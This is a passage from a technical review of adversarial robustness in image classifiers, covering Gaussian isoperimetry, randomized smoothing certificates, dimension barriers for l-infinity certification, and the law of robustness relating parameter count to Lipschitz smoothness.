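These results help explain the gap on CIFAR-10 between trained networks and the concentration estimates, which are based only on mistakes on natural images. A network that rarely errs on photographs can err much more often on noisy photographs, and those errors must lie close to most of the noisy photographs. The inequality does not explain why networks make so many mistakes in noise. Training on noisy images reduces these mistakes but does not eliminate them. At σ = 0.15, one network correctly labeled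 99.9% of its noisy CIFAR-10 training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

The nearest error can be far from x only if the error rate under noise is extremely low. For a network with a flat boundary and noise of σ = 0.6, a distance of more than 5 requires an error rate below about 4 in 10¹⁷.

MNIST is an exception to the pattern. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small ℓ∞ perturbations but classified only 78.2% of images correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that the robust network seems to apply a threshold to each pixel, which cancels small changes but makes the boundary far from flat.

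They also recommend measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise as a quick check on new defences. Several published defences had only made it harder for attacks to follow the network's gradient, and none of these improved accuracy in noise.

### Why random noise misses nearby errors

A network can withstand large random changes to an image and still fail under tiny chosen ones. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, and fooled it on 94.2% of test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the successful attack. Only 2.5% of these images had even one random perturbation that fooled the network.

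High dimension accounts for this. An attacker moves straight towards the boundary, while a random perturbation spreads its length over all d coordinates. Only about 1/√d of its length typically points towards the boundary, or one part in 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Sutton and colleagues prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance ε from x, a random point within distance r of x falls on the other side with probability at most

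½(1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2).

For r = 10ε and d = 150,528, this is about 10⁻³²⁹.

A flat boundary at the distance found by the attack does not explain all of their results. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, the chance that one random draw fools the network would be at most about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should fool it on at most 0.02% of images. In the typical two-class problem, they fooled it on 41% of the images where the attack had succeeded. Either the boundaries were curved or the attack missed closer errors. Flat boundaries at about 0.6 of the distance found by the attack would be enough to explain the 41%.

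Sutton and colleagues conclude that methods which certify robustness by adding noise may need exponentially many samples in high dimension, which is true if the length of the noise stays fixed as d grows. If σ stays fixed instead, the length grows as σ√d. Setting r = σ√d in their bound gives about ½ exp(−ε²/(2σ²)), which does not depend on d. For a flat boundary at distance ε = 2.33σ, this is about 3%, and the exact probability is 1%. Detecting such a boundary takes the same number of samples for small and large images.

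### A guarantee from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, which Pal and colleagues compared with their own method, converts a classifier's accuracy under random noise into a certificate of robustness. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common label that a base classifier f gives to noisy copies of the input. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced the method as a certified defence, and Li and colleagues improved its guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise.

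Suppose f gives the most common label to noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and the second most common label with probability p_B. Then g returns the same label at every point within ℓ2 distance

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/2

of x. With only two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A and the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, it is 1.16.

The proof asks how much a shift of the input from x to x + v can change these probabilities.

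1. The density of copies of x + v, divided by the density of copies of x, is exp(v·(z − x)/σ² − ‖v‖²/(2σ²)) at a point z. This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of v.
2. Let A be the region that f gives the most common label. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all regions with probability p_A before the shift, the one with the lowest probability after it consists of the points with the smallest density ratios. Replacing some of these points with others of equal probability before the shift could only raise the probability after it.
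3. By step 1, the points with the smallest ratios form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to v. After the shift its probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ), so A has at least this probability.
4. The same argument in the other direction shows that any other label has probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖/σ) after the shift.
5. The first label stays ahead as long as the bound in step 3 exceeds the bound in step 4, which is true when ‖v‖ is below the stated radius.

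The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so f can be a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone. For every longer shift, some base classifier with these probabilities has a smoothed version that changes its label.

A smoothed classifier can be much more robust than its certificate guarantees. Suppose the base classifier f returns "dog" on an interval centred at x that contains 49% of the noisy copies of x, and "cat" everywhere else. Moving the input away from x only makes "dog" less likely, so the smoothed classifier g returns "cat" everywhere, but its certified radius at x is only 0.025σ.

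When there are two labels and the majority label is correct, the radius equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ = 1 − p_A is the error rate in noise. The same expression appears in the bound of Ford and colleagues. It is an upper limit on the distance from a typical noisy copy to an error of f, and a lower limit on the distance from x to a change in g's label.

### Shifting a set and enlarging it

The certificate has an equivalent form that resembles the isoperimetric inequality. If p(x) is the probability that f gives a certain label to a noisy copy of x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) derives this from the lemma of Cohen and colleagues. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves it directly by showing that, for a given value of p(x), p is steepest when the label's region is a half-space.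 The slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, and converting to the Φ⁻¹ scale divides it by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), leaving 1/σ.

For a set A of standard Gaussian measure Φ(a), the two theorems give bounds in opposite directions:

- Shifting A by a distance ε in one direction gives a set of measure at most Φ(a + ε).
- Enlarging A by ε in every direction gives a set of measure at least Φ(a + ε).

Half-spaces attain both bounds. *Rigidity phenomenons for an infinite dimension diffusion operator* (2017) recounts that Bakry and Ledoux proved the Lipschitz property in a more general setting, as a "reverse isoperimetric inequality". Mossel and Neeman describe Ledoux's proof of the ordinary inequality, which gradually smooths a function and shows that the right side of Bobkov's inequality never increases. In the limit, the function is constant and the right side has fallen to the value of the left side.

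*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) prints the Lipschitz constant as σ instead of 1/σ. At σ = 0.5, using the printed value would make every certified radius four times too large.

### The cost of estimating a probability

We cannot calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. This bound replaces p_A in the formula, and one minus the bound replaces p_B. If the bound is one half or less, the method gives no certificate. In the example with σ = 0.5, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies receive the guessed label, allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by about 0.02.

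The number of samples also limits the largest possible radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the confidence bound is only

0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993,

which gives a radius of 3.81σ. A radius of 4σ would require about 218,000 copies, and 5σ about 24 million.

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. Predicting its label without a certificate, using 100 noisy copies of the image, took 0.15 seconds. To avoid returning the wrong label, the program abstains when the two most common labels among the copies are almost tied. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may therefore be able to make it abstain by bringing the top label's probability close to one half.

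The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the given value.

| Certified ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 (as printed) | 19% | 57% (as printed) |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

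If the certificates used 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.91, so the third row must contain a mistake. The 19% probably belongs to the classifier with σ = 1.

More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. The certified radii are also much smaller than the noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a length of about 97, while the certified radius in the first row is 0.5.

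Classifiers can tolerate more noise at higher resolution. If we enlarge an image by replacing each pixel with a b by b block, as with the MNIST digits, averaging each block divides the noise by b, so σ and the certified radius can both be b times as large.

### Flipped bits and replaced tokens

The Neyman–Pearson argument also works on bit strings. Suppose the noise flips each bit independently with probability 0.4, and an attacker flips r bits of the input x. The ratio of a noisy string's probability when the noise is added to x to its probability when the noise is added to the attacked input depends only on how many of the r attacked bits match x. The worst region for the certificate therefore consists of the strings that match x in most of these bits. On the attacked bits, this region is a Hamming ball, which replaces the half-space as the worst case.

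With two labels and p_A = 0.99, an exact calculation certifies 33 flips but not 34. As in Gaussian space, the noise is much larger than the certified change. In a string of 10,000 bits, it flips about 4,000. If the noise flips bits with probability β, the certified number is roughly

β(1 − β)(Φ⁻¹(p_A)/(1 − 2β))²,

as long as this number is not too small. Squaring the Gaussian radius is natural here because Hamming distance is the square of ℓ2 distance on bit strings.

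For words or image patches, hiding parts of the input is simpler. Suppose the smoothed classifier masks each token (a word or part of a word) with probability 95% and returns the most common label for the masked copies. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the mask hides all of them with probability 0.95^r, and f then receives the same input as it would have without the attack. The probability of any label therefore changes by at most 1 − 0.95^r. With two labels and p_A = 0.99, the majority label cannot change as long as 0.95^r is above 0.51, so the certificate covers up to 13 replacements. This holds for texts of any length, but f must recognise the label from about one token in 20.

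According to *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), other researchers have extended smoothing to ℓ0 changes, rotations and translations of images, and attacks on training data.

### The dimension barrier for ℓ∞ attacks

A change of up to ε in every coordinate can have an ℓ2 size of ε√d, so dividing a certified ℓ2 radius by √d gives a certified ℓ∞ radius, as the review *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the radius of 1.16 becomes 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with p_A = 0.99 would require a σ of 5.2, over five times the brightness range.

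Two simple classifiers show why a better calculation from the same probabilities cannot improve the ℓ∞ guarantee. The first compares a single channel value with a threshold 1.16 away from its value in x. The second compares the sum of all channel values with a threshold, chosen so that its boundary is also at ℓ2 distance 1.16 from x. At σ = 0.5, both have p_A = 0.99, but an ℓ∞ attacker needs a change of 1.16 to fool the first and only 0.003 to fool the second. A certificate that depends only on p_A must hold for both, so it can guarantee no more than 0.003.

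Changing the noise distribution does not remove the barrier either. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) study a broad class of distributions whose noise is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. They show that for p > 2, the largest ℓp radius such noise can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), a rate Gaussian noise already achieves. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allow any noise distribution that guarantees robustness for every base classifier. They prove that for ℓ∞ changes of size ε, the standard deviation of the noise must grow at least in proportion to ε√d for 99% of pixels, so the noise eventually overwhelms the image as d increases.

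*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) notes that these barriers apply to methods that use only the probability of a correct answer under noise. Methods that use more information about f could give larger certificates, but one earlier method of this kind was 100 times slower.

For ℓ2 attacks, there is no comparable barrier at a fixed noise level. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that the ℓ2 radius shrinks as d grows, because the upper limit it cites has a factor of 5/√d. But for Gaussian noise the other factor is about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ in every dimension.

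### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1 has risen from 37% in 2019 (Cohen and colleagues) to 67.0% with the diffusion-based method in the 2026 comparison by Emmanouilidis and colleagues. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, still describes Cohen and colleagues' form of certificate as the best performing for randomized smoothing.

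Some recent figures are much higher but less well supported. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that 85.0% of CIFAR-10 images have a certified ℓ1 radius of at least 1, compared with 59.4% for the best earlier method in its table. At radius 3, the figures are 81.0% and 29.2%. The new method approximates the network near each input by a linear function and calculates the effect of the noise on that function, instead of estimating the label probabilities from many noisy copies of the input. Unless the method bounds the error of this approximation, its figures are estimates, not guarantees comparable to the older ones.

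A certificate can also fall far below the robustness measured with adversarial attacks. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests classifiers that detect network intrusions. The measured robustness exceeded the certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to using only 200 noisy copies per input, which makes the confidence bound conservative. The test probably contributed too, because the attacks targeted a different model and might have succeeded more often against the smoothed classifier. The measured robustness also leaves out inputs that the classifier got wrong before any attack, whereas certified accuracy normally counts them as failures.

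## What does isoperimetry say about the networks themselves?

Isoperimetry also limits how smoothly a network of a given size can fit noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting such labels with a small Lipschitz constant takes far more parameters than fitting them at all. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, such as a network's weights.)

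### Smooth functions are nearly constant

Let f be a function with Lipschitz constant L and median m. The set where f is at most m has measure at least one half, and f can exceed m by t or more only at points at least t/L away from that set. The concentration function at t/L therefore bounds the share of points where f exceeds m by at least t. The same bound holds for values below the median, so on a concentrated space a function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its median at most points.

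Bubeck and Sellke scale the inputs to a typical length of about 1, which for a Gaussian means a variance of 1/d per coordinate. They say that a distribution satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if, for every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L,

probability that f(x) differs from its mean by t or more ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

For the scaled Gaussian, c = 1. In 3,072 dimensions, a function with L = 1 stays within 0.1 of its median on all but about three inputs in 100 million, even though two random inputs are typically 1.41 apart and the function could differ by that much between them.

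### Why fitting noise takes many parameters

The proof is simplest when the labels are pure noise. Suppose we label N Gaussian inputs 1 or −1 by coin toss, with half getting each label.

1. Choose one function f with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. The set where f is at least 1 and the set where it is at most −1 are at least 2/L apart. By the Gaussian isoperimetric theorem, the smaller of the two has measure at most Φ(−√d/L), which is below exp(−d/(2L²)). To fit the labels exactly, f needs N/2 of the inputs to fall into that set, which has probability at most exp(−Nd/(4L²)).
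2. Now take M such functions. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most M times as large (the union bound). It is tiny unless L is at least about √(Nd/(4 ln M)).
3. A network with P parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but a finite grid of parameter settings approximates them all. The number of grid points grows exponentially with P, so ln M is about P times a logarithmic factor.

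Together, these steps show that L is at least of order √(Nd/P). With 50,000 inputs in 3,072 dimensions, 100,000 parameters and a logarithmic factor of 20, L must be at least about 4.

Real labels are only partly noise, and a network need not fit them exactly. Let σ² be the noise level, the average variance of the label y once the input x is known. If the true label is 1 or −1 and one label in ten is wrong, σ² is 0.36. No function can have a lower mean squared error on new data, so a lower error on the training data means that the function has fitted some of the noise. The law of robustness states that, with high probability, every function f in the family satisfies

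if the mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε, then L ≥ (ε/σ)√(Nd/P), up to constants and logarithms.

The general proof shows that such an f must correlate with the noise. Since f is nearly constant on typical inputs, a fixed f has this correlation only with very small probability. The grid and the union bound then complete the argument as before.

The law is close to the best possible. In high dimension, random inputs of length 1 are almost always at least 1 apart, unless there are exponentially many. We can therefore place a separate bump of radius ½ around each input, with its height equal to the input's label. The sum of these bumps fits every label with L = 2 and needs N(d + 1) parameters to store the inputs and labels. Bubeck and Sellke show that projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions gives similar constructions with fewer parameters and larger L.

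A smooth fit can be useless for prediction. The function built from bumps, for example, is zero at almost every new input. On a single Gaussian, any function with L well below √d is nearly constant on new inputs, so it cannot predict labels that vary. A function can be both smooth and accurate if the data are a mixture of separate components and the label depends mainly on which component the input comes from. The law also covers such mixtures.

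### The assumptions

The training examples must be independent draws from one distribution. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry or from a mixture of k such distributions, with k small enough compared with N that 10⁴ k ln(8k/δ) ≤ Nε², where δ is the failure probability. The theorem also requires d to be at least a constant times cL²σ²/ε².

The law would be false without label noise. If the correct labels follow a smooth function, a family containing only that function fits them perfectly, however many examples there are.

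The parameters must also be bounded, typically by a fixed power of N and d, and a small change in them must change the function only slightly. If the parameters lie in a region of diameter W and moving them by t changes the output by at most Jt, the logarithmic factor in the law is ln(1 + 60WJ/ε). Bubeck and Sellke show why the weights must be bounded by constructing a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter. The network fits at least three quarters of up to 2^d/100 random labels, with L of order at most d^(3/2). Its parameter is an index into a very long list of functions, so it may have to be as large as 2^(2^d).

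In a network with D layers, J can grow exponentially with D, which weakens the bound to √(Nd/(DP)). Depth has little effect if the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays moderate. Compressing a large network doesn't avoid the law, because if only s of the P weights are nonzero, s ln P roughly replaces P in the bound.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Under the law, a network needs about Nd parameters to keep L near 1. Bubeck and Sellke compared this number with the sizes of robustly trained networks. They replaced the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension, because images probably lie near a lower-dimensional surface.

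| Images | N | Effective dimension | Predicted parameters (Nd) | Robustly trained networks by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 15 to 150 | 10⁶ to 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ |
| ImageNet | 14 million | about 700 to 7,000 | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ | 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

The MNIST networks come from experiments by Madry and colleagues in 2018. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke suggest that robust models may not have existed yet simply because networks were about 100 times too small.

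Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the law concerns training error and the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. The noise level of these datasets is also a guess. The effective dimension matters most. One published estimate they cite is about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the prediction to about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, a size networks had already reached. They argue that the relevant dimension may be higher, because a small surface is more concentrated than a large one of the same dimension.

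The theorem does not imply these estimates. If each MNIST digit is one component of the mixture and δ is 10%, the condition on k requires more than 660,000 examples, eleven times as many as MNIST has. The theorem's constants are probably far from optimal, but the estimates set every constant to 1 and use only the form of the law.

### Steep slopes far from typical inputs

A function with a large Lipschitz constant is steep somewhere, but not necessarily near typical inputs. Suppose a network labels everything correctly except in a tiny ball around each mislabelled training image, where it has memorised the wrong label. Its Lipschitz constant is very large, but if new images rarely fall near these balls, its adversarial risk is almost zero. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels and still have an exponentially small average squared slope.

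The law is therefore weaker evidence of vulnerability than a bound on the neighbourhood of the error region, but it does limit one kind of robustness certificate. If the sign of a score function f with Lipschitz constant L determines the label, the label at x cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/L. A small network that has fitted noise must have a large L, so this method certifies only small radii for it, even where the network is robust. The law does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments from 2020 in which early stopping improved robustness.

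### Without isoperimetry

In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) allow any distribution of inputs within the unit ball. Their lower bound on L is of order ε√(N/P), without the factor √d. They suggest that about N parameters may therefore be enough for a smooth fit, but a weaker lower bound does not show that fewer parameters suffice.

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) explains why the weaker bound also adds little. Any function with values between −1 and 1 already satisfies a tail bound that does not involve L. A bound based only on the diameter of the input space improves on this when L is below 2 divided by the diameter, or 1 for the unit ball. Isoperimetry improves on it for all L up to about √(d/c).

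A second theorem by Wu and colleagues gives a lower bound of order εN^(1/d) for networks of any size. With enough examples, some inputs with different noisy labels must lie close together, so any function that fits them is steep. The bound matters only in low dimension. For 60,000 examples, N^(1/d) is 3 if d = 10 but only 1.01 if d = 784.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to accuracy under attack on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes one connection explicit. An attack of ℓ2 size ρ changes the output of f by at most Lρ, so a mean squared training error of r rises to at most (√r + Lρ)² under attack. On new data, the error is at least σ² even without an attack. With σ² = 0.36, r = 0.09 and Lρ = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.16, less than half the error on new data. A network that fits noise smoothly can therefore look much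 more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

### Average distance to the decision boundary

Lipschitz constants are a poor measure for classifiers. A classifier that outputs only 1 or −1 jumps at its decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant if its two regions touch. If the classifier takes the sign of a smooth score, multiplying the score by 100 multiplies the score's Lipschitz constant by 100 without changing any labels. Von Berg and colleagues instead use class stability S(f), the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. Class stability also answers the objection about steep slopes in remote places, because low class stability means typical inputs are close to the boundary.

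Their theorem concerns a finite family of classifiers on inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. Let P be the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which corresponds to the number of parameters, and suppose P ≥ N. Let R be the lowest error rate on new data in the family, with R ≥ ε. If N is large enough and the region labelled 1 is closed, then with high probability every classifier with a training error of at most R − ε has

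S(f) < max{(3K/ε)√(cP/(Nd)), √((8c/d) ln(6K/ε))},

where K is an unspecified constant. When P is close to N, both terms are of order 1/√d, while the inputs have length about 1. Von Berg and colleagues conclude that high stability requires P to be of order Nd.

For a single Gaussian, however, the isoperimetric theorem already gives a limit of this order. If both labels are equally common, the average distance to the boundary is at most 0.8/√d, regardless of the number of parameters or training error. A classifier can have stability near 1 only if it gives almost all inputs the same label. The theorem would be more informative for mixtures, where the boundary can run between the components. Von Berg and colleagues state that their results extend to mixtures.

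The proof does not carry over directly to infinite families, because a tiny change in the parameters can flip many labels. For example, the sign of w·tanh(x) reverses almost everywhere when w changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. For classifiers that take the sign of a score g, von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average of |g| divided by the Lipschitz constant of g. This ratio does not change when g is rescaled, and is never larger than S(f). A similar law holds for this ratio, with an extra logarithmic factor that depends on the spacing of the parameter grid. The main text states this law for any spacing, but the grid must be fine enough to keep the approximation error small.

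The experiments used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the analysed networks reached at least 99% training accuracy. Class stability, estimated with adversarial attacks, increased with width and then levelled off, much like test accuracy. The size of the weights followed test accuracy less closely. Networks with step activations showed the same trend on MNIST, although their scores are discontinuous.

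These results agree with earlier reports that larger networks are more robust, but they don't test whether the extra parameters are necessary. The fully connected networks also reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A further experiment used Gaussian inputs with 784 coordinates to study the isoperimetry assumption. At low variance, stability rose with width and then levelled off, but at high variance it dropped for the widest networks. Von Berg and colleagues attribute the drop to weaker concentration. However, raising the variance only rescales the inputs, which stay exactly as concentrated relative to their typical length. The drop more likely comes from how training responds to larger inputs.

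### Networks with random weights

A network's weights are usually random before training, and isoperimetry shows that such a network has adversarial examples near almost any given input. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) reviews earlier proofs of this for fully connected networks. Daniely and Shacham proved it in 2020 for ReLU networks (which replace negative values with zero) whose layers become narrower. Bubeck, Bartlett and others then weakened the condition on width and showed that a single gradient step finds an adversarial example. Montanari and Wu removed the condition on width.

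Daniely extends the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position of the input. The input x₀ is fixed and consists of n positions with d numbers each. The first layer's filters are drawn from a rotation-invariant distribution, such as independent Gaussian weights. In the simplest version, d is even and all activations are odd functions, so f(−x) = −f(x). The later layers can have any width, depth and weights, as long as they are independent of the first. The network's label is the sign of its output.

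1. Rotating the vector at every position in the same way has the same effect as rotating the filters. A random network at x₀ therefore behaves like a fixed network at a randomly rotated copy of x₀.
2. Because f is odd and d is even, reversing the sign of x₀ is a rotation that reverses the sign of the output. The rotations that give a positive output and those that give a negative one therefore have equal measure.
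3. The group of rotations in d dimensions, written SO(d), is a concentrated space. Almost every rotation is close to both sets, so a small further rotation changes the label.

With probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−τ²/32), either f(x₀) is exactly zero or some input with a different label lies within a distance of

τ‖x₀‖/√(d − 2)

of x₀. The distance can be smaller if the vectors at different positions point in different directions. For a probability of 99%, τ is about 13. In a fully connected network (n = 1), the perturbation is then at most 24% of the input's length for a 32 by 32 colour image and 3.4% for a 224 by 224 one. Applying the spherical inequality directly would reduce these figures to about a fifth.

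For a convolutional network, d is the number of values at one position, not in the whole image. A colour image has three values per pixel, far too few for a useful bound. If the filters cover separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each patch can count as one position with d = 768, but the guaranteed distance is still up to 47% of the image's length.

Daniely also proves a version for convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth. ReLU is not an odd function, so the two labels need not be equally common, but with high probability each still covers at least a 1/ln d share of the rotations. This possible imbalance increases the perturbation by a logarithmic factor. Daniely's proof gives no method for finding the adversarial example, unlike the earlier proofs for fully connected networks.

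These theorems imply little about trained networks because training adapts the filters to the data, so their distribution is no longer the same in every direction. In the experiment with two concentric spheres, for example, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that had no adversarial examples. For a fixed, trained network with odd activations, steps 2 and 3 still apply to randomly rotated inputs, but a random rotation of all the pixel values turns a photograph into noise. An untrained network's labels are also arbitrary, so a change of label is not a mistake. Daniely cites proofs that some trained two-layer networks have adversarial examples, but those proofs concern how training changes the weights, which the rotation argument does not address.
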